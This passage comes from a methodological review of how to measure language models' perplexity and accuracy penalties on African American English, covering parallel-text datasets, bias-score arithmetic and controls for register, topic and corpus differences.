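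Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing general detectors on better-matched essays in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. Twelve detectors gave the learners' essays higher average scores for being machine-written, but only three by more than 0.05. Two of those three were worse than chance at telling human essays from machine-written ones in a separate test. The most accurate detector had a difference of 0.001.

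Stowe and colleagues also fitted regressions that control for the length and perplexity of each essay. In most of them, English learners were still more likely to be flagged. Controlling for length makes sense because learners may write shorter essays, but controlling for perplexity is more questionable. If learners' simpler wording lowers perplexity and low perplexity triggers the detector, then holding perplexity constant removes part of the effect the study set out to find.

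*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that audits have repeatedly found that detectors falsely flag non-native writers more often, and that even detectors trained on labeled examples largely respond to how typical a text is. How typical a text is may depend partly on the task. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had the same models write Russian texts on the same topics under differently worded instructions. The wording alone shifted the scores of all four detection methods, three in one direction and one in the other. If non-native writers more often write to a strict examination format, a detector could flag them more often because of the format as well as their English.

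## Parallel texts: the same message in two dialects

Researchers can control for topic by expressing the same message in both AAE and SAE and comparing a model's loss on the two versions. If both versions are about an unpaid phone bill, the topic adds roughly the same loss to each, so its effect mostly cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. Pairing also reduces chance error, because two versions of one message usually differ far less than separate messages do.

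Anything else that changes between the two versions stays in the difference, and rewriters often change more than the dialect.

### Four ways to make pairs

In *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) started with AAE tweets of at least 15 words from TwitterAAE, all with African American scores of 99.9% or more. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write an SAE version of each, which gave 2,019 pairs. They describe the pairs as differing only in grammar and dialect vocabulary, but they also told workers to expand acronyms or replace them with an equivalent. A worker given the tweet about the dying phone would have had to replace "af", which people of all dialects type. AAE speakers checked 156 pairs and judged that 90% kept the original intent.

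Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, went in the other direction and converted SAE into 50 English dialects by rule. Their program analyzes the grammar of a sentence and can make 189 kinds of change, such as turning "he speaks English" into "he speak English". It always applies the features that a linguistic atlas lists as obligatory in a dialect, applies rare ones 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. The rules change grammar and word order but leave most of the vocabulary and spelling alone, so register hardly changes.

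The drawback is that nobody chose to write these sentences. Ziems and colleagues had 72 dialect speakers judge the output, but only one of them spoke urban AAE. Each of the 92 reported rules was right more than 81% of the time, but errors add up when several rules apply to one sentence. For Indian English, which has many features, only 66.1% of the converted questions passed.

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in math, logic, programming and planning, creating a benchmark called ReDial. The speakers edited one another's versions to keep them natural, and other checkers confirmed that the numbers and conditions had not changed. On average, models solved 59.7% of the SAE problems and 52.9% of the AAE ones. Accuracy fell less when Lin and colleagues instead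 altered the SAE problems automatically, partly by inserting AAE features. The automatic changes may miss much of what makes AAE distinctive, but the speakers may also have made formal problems more casual.

The largest set of parallel texts, REAL-AAE, comes from the July 2026 paper *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 tweets from TwitterAAE into SAE and then translated the SAE back into AAE, so each entry has three texts. Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 entries. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the SAE version kept the meaning. That figure measures their agreement and doesn't directly show how often the translation was right.

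| Who makes the second version | Original | What can change besides dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | AAE tweet | Acronyms, slang, spelling, punctuation |
| A program with grammar rules | SAE text | Little, but it may combine features in ways no speaker would |
| AAE speakers | SAE problem | Formality |
| A language model | AAE tweet | Spelling, capitals, punctuation, and the model's own style |

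Which version was written first also matters. When the SAE version is the original, it may be a published text that was in the models' training data. ReDial draws on HumanEval and GSM8K, two widely used benchmarks. A model that has memorized a GSM8K problem would have low loss on the original and higher loss on any rewording, including one in SAE.

### Four combinations of context and continuation

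*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tests whether a model's predictions adjust when the preceding text is in AAE. It splits each tweet and its SAE translation into a context and a continuation at roughly matching points, which gives four combinations. For example, the AAE context "But I ain't doing no dishes" can come before either "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

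They tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After an SAE context, all six had lower perplexity on the SAE continuation than on the AAE one, as one would expect. But the same was true after an AAE context. The table gives perplexities on 2,000 test pairs when context and continuation were in the same dialect.

| Model | AAE after AAE | SAE after SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 142.8 | 28.1 | 5.1 |
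| Phi-4 | 123.9 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.7 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3 | 85.8 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 82.8 | 23.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 133.4 | 56.3 | 2.4 |

The paper concludes that models "fail to adapt to AAE context". It summarizes the bias in a log-probability score, which starts from how far the continuation in the matching dialect leads the other one:

lead after an SAE context = log P(SAE continuation) − log P(AAE continuation)

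lead after an AAE context = log P(AAE continuation) − log P(SAE continuation)

The score is the lead after an SAE context minus the lead after an AAE context, averaged over all pairs.

To see what this measures, let a be the general advantage of the SAE continuation, which it has whatever the context. Let m be the amount that a matching context adds to a continuation's lead. After an SAE context, the matching continuation has both on its side and leads by a + m. After an AAE context, it has only the match on its side and leads by m − a. So:

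score = (a + m) − (m − a) = 2a

The m cancels, so the score is twice the general advantage of SAE, however much the model adapts to the dialect of the context. A model with a = 30 and m = 0 and a model with a = 30 and m = 40 both score 60. The first does not adapt at all, while the second gives the AAE continuation the higher probability after an AAE context, by 10 units. Adding the two leads instead of subtracting them would give 2m, which measures adaptation.

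The reported scores are 60.6 for Phi-4 and 34.9 for Llama-3.1-70B. The general advantage of the SAE continuation is therefore about 30 natural-log units for Phi-4 and 17 for Llama-3.1-70B, in total rather than per token.

Lower perplexity on SAE after an AAE context indicates that a is larger than m, but m could still be well above zero. The paper's multiple-choice test, which showed each model a context and both continuations and asked which followed better, suggests that m is well above zero. Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 20.9% of the time after an SAE context and 40.1% after an AAE context. For Gemma 3, the share rose from 33.8% to 63.4%. Only DeepSeek-R1 stayed at about 50% after both.

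Some of this apparent adaptation comes from how the researchers cut the texts. If the cuts in the two versions don't line up, a continuation from the other version repeats or skips a word, which makes it a poor choice whatever its dialect. When the researchers cut at the midpoint instead, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE context 60.1% of the time, up from 40.1%. They rely mainly on the log-probability score because it barely changed. But misaligned cuts favor the matching continuation in both contexts, as adaptation does, so their effect cancels out of the score for the same reason that m does. The score's stability is therefore not evidence that the models fail to adapt.

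A person wrote each AAE tweet and a language model wrote its SAE version, so the general advantage may come partly from SAE and partly from machine-written text. The back-translated AAE would control for this, since the same model wrote it. The paper uses the back-translations to check how consistently models classify a tweet's sentiment, but does not report their perplexity.

The paper also tries to reduce the bias by adding a vector to a model's activations that shifts them toward the activations AAE text produces. This lowered Phi-4's perplexity on AAE continuations from 123.9 to 107.4, which is still almost four times its perplexity on SAE continuations. Yet when three AAE speakers compared text the models generated with and without the vector, they judged the adjusted text a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unadjusted text in 9.8%. The vector can therefore change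 the dialect of a model's writing a lot while reducing its perplexity gap only a little.

### Token counts, entropy and log loss

*The Dialect Tax* (August 2026) compares paired texts at several stages, from splitting text into tokens to scoring a model's answers. It uses Groenwold and colleagues' tweets, text converted with Multi-VALUE, and an edited version of ReDial.

The AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions across seven tokenizers. Among the rule-made texts, the AAE, Appalachian and Chicano versions had more tokens than the SAE originals, but the Indian and Singaporean versions had fewer. Token counts predicted perplexity poorly in these texts. The Singaporean versions had the fewest tokens but almost five times the perplexity of SAE, while the Chicano versions had more tokens than SAE but only about one and a half times its perplexity.

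The paper then uses nine models to measure input entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens, on ReDial. The average entropy was higher for the AAE version in 93.0% of pairs.

This predictive entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, whereas log loss also depends on which token comes next. Suppose that after "She", a model assigns probability 15/16 to "is" and 1/16 to "a". The entropy is about 0.34 bits, because nearly all of the probability is on one word. But if the next word is "a", the log loss is 4 bits. A model can therefore have low entropy where dialect grammar causes a high loss. Higher entropy on AAE means that the models' probabilities are more spread out, which is compatible with a dialect penalty but doesn't measure one.

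To test whether the tokenizer was responsible, the researcher split the problems into single characters before giving them to the same models. Input entropy was still higher for AAE in 93.0% of pairs, and the gap in accuracy widened for five models and narrowed for four. So the way the tokenizer splits AAE words in the input does not explain the whole difference. But the test can't rule out an effect during training, because all nine models were trained on text split in the usual way.

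*The Dialect Tax* also reports log loss. Nine models without chat training all had higher loss on the AAE problems, by an average of 0.56 natural-log units per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.75. The paper also gives perplexity ratios, as medians across a larger group of models, for three sets of pairs and for the same SAE texts with a random 5% of characters replaced.

| How the AAE version was made | AAE perplexity ÷ SAE perplexity | Share of pairs with higher perplexity on AAE | Perplexity with 5% of characters replaced ÷ SAE perplexity |
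|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar rules (Multi-VALUE) | 3.13 | 100% | 3.08 |
| Crowd workers' pairs, with AAE as the original | 2.89 | 92% | 2.33 |
| AAE speakers (ReDial) | 1.65 | 96% | 1.36 |

The AAE version usually has higher perplexity, whichever method researchers used to make the pairs. Since the methods have different weaknesses, this is good evidence that some dialect penalty exists. Pairs made by rules are especially useful evidence because spelling and slang hardly change between versions.

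Random errors, like AAE, raise perplexity least on ReDial, perhaps because its problems are long and repetitive, which gives a model more context. The ratio of 1.65 therefore doesn't show that AAE written by speakers is easier for models than AAE made by rules. The order reverses when each is compared with random errors in the same texts. On a logarithmic scale, the speakers' AAE raises loss about 1.6 times as much as the errors do, and the rule-made AAE raises it about as much as the errors do.

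Per-token ratios can also mislead on their own. Writing Groenwold and colleagues' SAE tweets in aLtErNaTiNg capitals lowered their perplexity to 0.38 times its normal value, presumably because the capitals break words into many small pieces. This is less of a concern for AAE, because the AAE tweets average 21 words and the SAE versions 22. If SAE takes about 1.3 tokens per word, both versions have about 29 tokens, and a ratio of 2.89 means roughly 44 extra bits per tweet.

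That is a large increase for grammar alone to cause. In the comparisons by Koenecke and colleagues, such as "he a pastor" with and without the copula, the largest increase was about 10 bits. Either these tweets each contain several grammatical features that raise the loss, or much of the extra loss comes from spelling and slang. The second explanation seems likely, since the procedure behind TwitterAAE selects tweets by their words.

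### Gradients, reward models and accuracy

*The Dialect Tax* also compares what a model would learn from each version. When a model trains on a text, the gradient specifies how each parameter should change to lower the loss on that text. The paper computes gradients for the two versions of each problem and measures how similar their directions are, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.35 between an AAE problem and its own SAE version, but 0.57 between two unrelated SAE problems. The paper infers that changing the dialect disturbs learning more than changing the content.

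But this measure responds strongly to any change in how a text looks. Alternating capitals lowered the similarity to 0.29 without changing any words or their meaning. The unrelated SAE problems also come from the same few benchmarks and probably share formats and stock phrases, which would make their gradients more alike. The researcher did not train any models, so the result does not show that models learn more slowly from AAE.

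After a model's main training, developers often adjust it using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The paper tested ten reward models on identical correct answers to AAE and SAE versions of the same problems. Eight models' scores depended on the dialect, but in no consistent direction. On average, scores were higher with the SAE version for programming problems and with the AAE version for logic and planning, and all the differences were small.

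Another test scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens that occurred only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Unlike the parallel texts, these tokens are not translations of each other, so they differ in meaning and formality. "Wanna" is also common in casual writing by speakers of many dialects.

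The same examples suggest that the texts within each pair differ in register. The editing of ReDial may have increased this difference. For one group of math problems, the researcher used a language model to correct the grammar of the original questions. If the AAE versions did not get equivalent corrections, the editing made the two versions less alike for a reason unrelated to dialect.

Newer models still solve fewer problems in AAE than in SAE. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE. Relative to SAE, AAE lowered accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, while the types of random error and translation the paper tested lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Yet deleting 15% of the characters roughly doubles perplexity on these problems, raising it more than AAE does. The increase in perplexity is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

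### How much rewriting tidies a text

An example from REAL-AAE shows how much can change besides dialect. One tweet begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and continues "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp." Gemini rewrites the continuation as "when I'm on hold for less than one minute, it will hang up." Almost every difference is in spelling, capitals or punctuation. The only grammatical change, from "would" to "will", does not replace a distinctive feature of AAE. A lower loss on Gemini's version would therefore be little evidence that a model penalizes AAE grammar.

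The researchers also removed all non-ASCII characters from the original tweets. This would delete curly apostrophes, turning "I’m" into "Im", and the translation would then restore the apostrophe.

Rewriting a text with a language model can lower its perplexity even when the model isn't asked to change the dialect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning, then measured each story's perplexity under GPT-2. The originals averaged 22.8.

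| Rewritten by | Mean perplexity | Original ÷ rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.8 | 1.05 |

The models used longer words, more commas and fewer contractions, so that "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". These changes were about as large when van Nuenen asked the models only to rewrite the stories, and about a third smaller when he asked them to preserve the author's voice.

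An effect of this size would explain only a small part of the difference in REAL-AAE. Dividing Phi-4's ratio of 4.6 by 1.29 leaves 3.6, and by Gemini's 1.05 leaves 4.4. But a rewriter has more to tidy in tweets than in these stories. The colloquial medical questions in the study by Mishra and colleagues had six times the perplexity of the textbook versions. Tidying could therefore account for anything from a small part of the ratio to most of it, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

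### Separating dialect from tidying

One remedy is to have the same person or program rewrite each text in both AAE and SAE, so that both versions carry the same writer's habits. For benchmark problems, the AAE speakers would also reword each problem in SAE, so that neither version is a text that models may have memorized.

REAL-AAE already contains most of what this test needs. Researchers could measure loss on the original tweet, the SAE translation and the back-translated AAE. The same model wrote both translations. If the difference in loss between them were small and the difference between the original and the back-translation were large, the model's tidying of the text would explain most of the published ratio. The back-translations may have their own problems, since a model can exaggerate a dialect or drift toward SAE, but annotators have marked those that sound natural, including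 578 in the test set.

Another remedy is to change spelling and grammar separately. This takes four versions of each message. The losses in the table are invented.

| | AAE grammar | SAE grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original spelling and capitals | "My Fone Kno Me So Well", 58 bits | "My Fone Knos Me So Well", 55 bits |
| Standard spelling and capitals | "My phone know me so well", 34 bits | "My phone knows me so well", 30 bits |

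An ordinary pair contains only the top-left and bottom-right versions, which differ by 28 bits. Comparing all four versions shows that AAE grammar adds 3 or 4 bits, depending on the spelling, and that the spelling and capitals add 24 or 25, depending on the grammar. Researchers should report both values for each, because an unusual spelling may change how a model handles the grammar around it. They also have to decide whether to count dialect respellings such as "den" with the grammar or with the spelling. Standardizing these separately from spellings such as "fone" would let readers choose.

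Minimal pairs are parallel texts that differ in a single grammatical feature. They would help check another finding in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, that tweets with features such as negative concord have the highest log-probability scores in all six models. The paper compares total scores across different tweets, so tweets with longer continuations tend to score higher whatever their grammar. Changing "I don't want no dinner" to "I don't want any dinner" would remove the negative concord and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

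Not every AAE feature has an SAE counterpart that differs in only one way. The closest SAE wording of habitual "be singing" is "usually sings", which adds an adverb and changes the verb form. A single AAE feature in otherwise standard text may also be unusual for AAE speakers, so it makes sense to test minimal pairs after both AAE and SAE contexts.

Token-level loss can help locate the difference within a sentence. Prins and colleagues record the perplexity of every token in both members of a minimal pair and calculate what share of the total change falls on the words that differ. They first tried this on pairs of nonsense-word strings, one of which contained a single real word, and most of the change fell on that word, as expected. In sentences about stereotypes, part of the change fell on the final period, which can happen if a model gives high probability to the sentence continuing.

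Their basic measure adds up absolute changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel. Keeping the signs is better for a dialect penalty. In the invented example "She a teacher", leaving out "is" saves 2 bits, "a" takes 6 more bits and "teacher" takes 1 more, so the penalty is 5 bits. With absolute values, the total would be 9.

In the tweet about the phone, a large increase in loss on "Fone" and "Upp" would suggest that spelling is the cause. An increase on "Me" could come from the missing "-s" in "Kno" or from that word's odd spelling. Comparing the four versions can distinguish these two causes. Because "Fone" and "phone" may split into different numbers of tokens, researchers have to add up the token losses within each word before comparing the versions.

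## Controls for corpora that cannot be paired

Paired texts such as those in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* keep the message the same in both dialects. But most of what people write has no counterpart in another dialect, and a rewritten tweet is no longer something anyone chose to post. Researchers who want to study tweets, interviews or news articles as people produced them therefore have to compare different messages. Converting perplexity into log loss or bits per character does not solve this problem, as Poelman and colleagues point out for comparisons between languages, because the texts are still different.

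### How the mix of texts can create a gap

Suppose a model has the following log losses per word, in natural-log units. All the numbers are invented.

| | Loss on news | Loss on tweets | Share of tweets in the corpus | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.5 | 4.0 | 20% | 2.80 | 16.4 |
| AAE | 2.7 | 4.2 | 90% | 4.05 | 57.4 |

Each corpus's average loss weights the losses in the two registers by their shares of the corpus. The average is 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 4.05 for AAE and 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.80 for SAE, so perplexity is 3.5 times as high on the AAE corpus. Within either register, however, the loss on AAE is only 0.2 higher, a perplexity ratio of 1.22.

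The mix of registers accounts for the other 1.05 of the 1.25 difference. The share of tweets is 70 percentage points higher in the AAE corpus, and loss is 1.5 higher on tweets than on news in both dialects, so the mix adds 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05.

A mix like this can also hide a difference in the opposite direction. If the loss on AAE were 0.2 lower than on SAE in each register (2.3 on news and 3.8 on tweets), the AAE average would be 3.65, still well above the SAE average of 2.80. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the model predicts AAE worse, even though it predicts AAE better in both registers.

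### Crossing dialect with register

The most direct remedy is to collect both dialects in every register and compare them only within registers. Differences in the mix of registers then can't create a perplexity gap between the dialects, even when register has a large effect on perplexity. In the medical questions of Mishra and colleagues, for example, rewording alone changed mean perplexity about sevenfold.

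Finding the texts is the hard part, because some registers have few in AAE. News reporters mostly write in the standard dialect, so a collection of AAE news would probably be small and unusual, perhaps mostly quotations and opinion columns. Dropping a register is safer than filling it with texts of another kind. Tweets, interviews, forum posts and song lyrics all exist in both dialects.

Crossing removes differences between the registers that researchers have named, but not differences within them. For example, one set of tweets may be mostly jokes between friends and another mostly comments on the news.

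It also shows whether dialect has the same effect in each register, which can't be assumed. Dunlap and McCoy compared AAE written by chatbots with AAE written or spoken by people. In the comparison with CORAAL interviews, GPT-4o used habitual "be" about 11 times per 10,000 sentences, and people used it 30 times. In the comparison with tweets, GPT-4o used it 88 times and people used it 44 times. So the model underused the feature relative to the interviews and overused it relative to the tweets. These are rates in generated text, not log losses, but a study of only one register would have missed this difference and probably generalized its result to the other.

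### Matching and weighting

A study that already has two unbalanced corpora can correct the mix by weighting the texts. In the invented example, tweets make up 90% of the AAE corpus and 20% of the SAE corpus, so each SAE tweet gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and each SAE news text a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The SAE average rises to 3.85, and the difference from AAE falls to 0.20.

Weighting makes the average less precise. If the SAE corpus has 1,000 texts of equal length, the 200 tweets get nearly all the weight, and the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 246 texts. If the corpus had no tweets, weighting could not help.

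Researchers should average the log losses and convert to perplexity at the end. Magnusson and colleagues also report plain averages of perplexity across domains, weighting each domain equally. For one of their models, a single set of scientific preprints with extreme perplexity accounted for almost all of one source's average.

Weighting by hand becomes impractical when a study must balance topic, length, year and source together, because few texts share the same combination. A propensity score reduces these characteristics to one number, the estimated probability that a text with those characteristics comes from the AAE corpus. The researcher then pairs AAE and SAE texts with similar scores, or weights texts so that the scores have the same distribution in both corpora.

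In *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) used such scores to compare speech recognition on the CORAAL clips from Koenecke and colleagues' study with recognition on interviews of white speakers aged 18 to 25. They used logistic regression to predict a clip's group from the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. They then matched each white speaker's clip to the CORAAL clip with the closest score, which left 922 clips in each group. Across four models, the average word error rate was 44.3% on the CORAAL clips and 31.8% on the white speakers' clips.

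The two sets still differed after matching. The CORAAL clips averaged 15.7 seconds and the others 13.0, even though clip length was one of the three characteristics in the score. The sets also differed in recording quality, which was not in the score. On an automatic scale from 1 to 5, the CORAAL clips scored 2.29 and the others, which were recorded in a sound-attenuated booth, scored 3.00. A study that uses matching should therefore report how similar the groups are afterwards, including on characteristics it did not match.

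Topic is harder to match than age because nobody records it. *Matching with Text Data* (2018), one of several works on this problem, describes how topic and overall sentiment can distort comparisons between groups of documents. It also reviews ways to pair documents by their content, for example with a statistical topic model.

Researchers should estimate the propensity score from dates, lengths, forums and topic labels, not from all the words in a text. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) finds that using all the words generally gives biased results, because the words are only a stand-in for the confounder. The problem would be worse in dialect research. A classifier that separates AAE tweets from SAE tweets by their words will rely on words like "finna" and "talmbout", so its score mostly measures dialect. Matching on that score would select the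 AAE tweets that look most like SAE, and the penalty would shrink because the study had discarded the tweets with the most dialect.

A cruder way to control topic avoids this problem. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) chose 250 common words, such as "school", "money" and "talking". They built 86,186 small corpora of English tweets from around the world, each containing exactly one tweet for every word on the list. All the corpora have the same register and roughly the same spread of subjects.

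Large differences in perplexity remained. Under a version of OPT with 2.7 billion parameters, American corpora averaged 1.17 standard deviations below the overall mean and Indian ones 1.06 above it. Dunn and colleagues report only standardized scores, so the ratio of the perplexities is unknown. They also acknowledge that the difference could reflect local names and facts as well as grammar and vocabulary. For example, two tweets that contain the word "school" can be about different schools.

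The same method would need some care with AAE. A keyword list that includes "talking" would miss a tweet that has "talmbout" instead, so the list would favor tweets in standard spelling. Researchers could add common respellings of each keyword.

Year and source matter partly because they affect whether a text was in the model's training data. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, points out that perplexity on text from the training data can approach 1, the lowest possible value. Websites copy newspaper articles far more often than ordinary people's tweets, so the articles are more likely to be in the training data. Matching the corpora by year doesn't remove this difference, but drawing both from texts written after the training data ends does.

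### One protocol for all groups

Matching corrects for differences between corpora after they have been collected. Researchers can avoid many of these differences by collecting every group's language in the same way, as the International Corpus of English project tried to do for countries.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* uses a corpus from Washington State that follows this plan. Its 112 speakers, from five ethnic groups, all read words aloud in the frame "write ___ today", played a word game, and talked freely in an interview, under the same recording conditions. The study tested four commercial programs on the reading task, with four speakers from each of four groups. The average error rate was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. Differences in equipment, region or transcription can't easily explain this gap, though four speakers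 are too few to represent a group.

The reading task is a good control for speech recognition, but it can't be used to compare perplexity, because everyone reads the same words and a language model has the same loss on every transcript. A perplexity study would need the free conversations, in which speakers choose their own subjects. A shared protocol removes differences in how researchers chose, recorded and transcribed speakers, but not in what speakers talk about or how comfortable they are with the interviewer. The Washington corpus also has only five African American speakers, compared with 68 white speakers.

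### The same speakers in several styles

If each person is recorded in more than one register, comparing the registers removes the effects of whatever stays constant about the person, such as age, upbringing and favorite subjects. Suppose a model's loss rises by 1.5 per word from SAE speakers' interviews to their tweets, and by 2.0 from AAE speakers' interviews to theirs. The 1.5 common to both groups is an estimate of the effect of changing register, and the extra 0.5 comes from something particular to AAE speakers' tweets, perhaps their spelling.

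This calculation assumes that people keep the same dialect in both registers, and they often don't. Someone who leaves out the copula in messages to friends may include it in an interview with a stranger, so the 0.5 could also come from the tweets containing more AAE grammar. Counting dialect features in each register would show how much people's dialect changed.

### Regression on dialect density

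Researchers can also avoid comparing corpora altogether. A single AAE corpus already contains sentences with many dialect features, a few or none. For log loss, the regression might look like this:

total log loss of a sentence = a + b × (number of AAE features) + c × (number of words) + speaker's own level + noise

The coefficient b is the extra loss associated with each additional dialect feature. If collection, period and transcription are the same for the whole corpus, they can't produce this extra loss. Because the equation includes a term for each speaker's own level of loss, the estimate of b comes largely from comparing sentences by the same person.

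Chang and colleagues did a simpler version with speech, using 150 clips for which Koenecke and colleagues had already calculated dialect density, the share of words with AAE features. Across four models, the correlation between dialect density and word error rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. The slopes were between 0.78 and 1.08, so ten more AAE features per hundred words went with roughly eight to eleven more errors. Most of those features were in pronunciation, so the slopes are a poor guide to perplexity on transcripts.

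Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, separated a phonological feature from a morphosyntactic one. They tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from CORAAL, controlling for age, gender and speaker. In utterances where a copula could appear and no word ended in the kind of consonant cluster they studied, omitting the copula was associated with an error rate 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher.

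This is stronger evidence about dialect grammar than a comparison between CORAAL and another corpus, but it is still observational. The utterances contained other AAE features that Mojarad and Tang did not count, and a person who drops the copula may also be speaking faster or more casually. Length could also matter, since a program that wrongly inserts "is" adds 33 percentage points to its error rate on a three-word utterance but only 8 on a twelve-word one. In utterances that also contained a consonant cluster, the copula effect was only 3.0 to 9.0 points, and Mojarad and Tang mention utterance length as one possible reason. Perplexity also depends on utterance length, so the regression above uses total loss and includes the number of words.

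Errors in counting features limit how accurate a regression can be. Mojarad and Tang's program for finding missing copulas in transcripts made one mistake in 300 test cases. But when two people listened for dropped consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", they agreed on only 60.3% of the words. Errors of this size usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The problem is milder for perplexity, since only features that appear in the text can affect the loss.

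### Reference models for each domain

All of these controls leave open whether one kind of text is simply less predictable than another, because nobody can measure the entropy floor. A reference model can help here. The researcher trains a small model on part of each corpus, tests it on the rest, and subtracts its loss from the loss of the model under study. The floor is the same for both models on the same text, so it cancels:

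loss of the studied model − loss of the reference model = misfit of the studied model − misfit of the reference model

Suppose the model under study has a loss of 4.2 on AAE tweets and 4.0 on SAE tweets. If each reference model has a loss of 3.9 on its own corpus, the model under study has an excess loss of 0.3 on AAE and 0.1 on SAE, and its training probably explains the difference. If the reference losses are instead 3.9 on AAE and 3.7 on SAE, the excess is 0.3 on both, and the AAE tweets are probably just less predictable. The method works only if the two reference models fit their own corpora about equally well.

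*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) trained language models on the text available for translating between Yorùbá and English and measured their perplexity on several domains. Adding the Bible to a training corpus of similar style lowered perplexity by only 8% in English and 11% in Yorùbá. Adding a small corpus from varied sources lowered it by 66% on Yorùbá texts about information technology, but by 1% on English books. High perplexity on a domain may therefore mean only that the training data contained nothing similar.

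One model, or one saved version of a model, is not enough for this purpose. Magnusson and colleagues tracked six models throughout training. In one of them, perplexity on TwitterAAE jumped suddenly in the final saved version, possibly because training had become briefly unstable shortly before. Someone who tested only that version could easily have attributed its high perplexity to the dialect.

### The spread within one dialect

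A perplexity gap between one AAE corpus and one SAE corpus is hard to interpret without knowing how much perplexity differs between corpora of the same dialect. If it differs more between AAE interviews and AAE lyrics than between the AAE and SAE corpora, the gap may have little to do with dialect.

For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) collected AAE from TwitterAAE, CORAAL, posts and comments from a Reddit forum, hip-hop lyrics, and Harlem focus groups about grief. AAE speakers rewrote the texts in the standard dialect. Language models then translated in both directions, and Deas and colleagues scored each translation by how many words it shared with the human version. The models generally scored lower when producing AAE, but the size of the gap varied by source. For GPT-4, it was largest on the tweets and smallest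 on the lyrics and focus groups.

Deas and colleagues suggest that the gap grows with the number of AAE features, which are frequent in the tweets and sparse in the focus groups. The lyrics fit this explanation less well, because they differed from their standard versions almost as much as the tweets did. On the word-overlap score, where 100 means the same words, the lyrics scored 67.8, the tweets 65.9 and CORAAL 84.1. With fewer than 65 texts per source, some of the variation could be chance. A study that used only tweets would have reported GPT-4's largest gap as its gap for AAE.

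Chang and colleagues also compared the difference between the two corpora with the differences between regions within each one. Error rates differed by 12.5 percentage points between the corpora, but by at most 6.2 points between regions in CORAAL and 7 in the corpus of white speakers. They took this as a sign that dialect mattered more than regional variation. The comparison is some evidence for that, but regions within one corpus share a protocol and much of the preparation, and the two corpora do not. Two SAE corpora from different projects might well differ by more than 7 points.

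Perplexity can also vary much more within one group than within another. Dunn and colleagues calculated the average perplexity of each city's tweets, in standardized units, and found a standard deviation of 0.19 across 26 places in the United Kingdom but 1.29 across 54 places in India. A sample of a few cities is therefore much more likely to badly misrepresent India than the United Kingdom.

### Placebo comparisons

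A placebo test applies the study's method to a case where the effect should be absent. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes it as a check for an association that should not exist if the design's assumptions are true. Epidemiologists use a closely related tool called a negative control.

For dialect, the placebo is a pair of corpora in the same dialect. In the invented example, a researcher could build one SAE corpus with 90% tweets and another with 20%. Their average losses would be 3.85 and 2.80, a gap of 1.05 with no difference in dialect. If weighting the registers removes the gap, the weighting works for this confounder.

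The choice of placebo determines which effects the test can detect. Dunn and colleagues took 153 places with plenty of data, split each place's tweets into two periods, and tested whether the perplexities differed. The difference was significant in five places for the model OPT and four for the model BLOOM. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about eight. So the results do not depend much on which tweets ended up in the sample. But both halves come from the same city and mention the same streets and politicians, so the test can't detect an effect of local names on the gap between countries.

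*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for epidemiologists, requires that the control be subject to the same confounding as the main comparison. It also recommends writing down the suspected sources of bias and their expected direction beforehand. To test HELM's gap in this way, one could draw two sets of white-aligned tweets, with one set matched to the African American-aligned half in length, emojis and casual respellings. Any gap between the two sets would show how large a difference those characteristics can produce without AAE.

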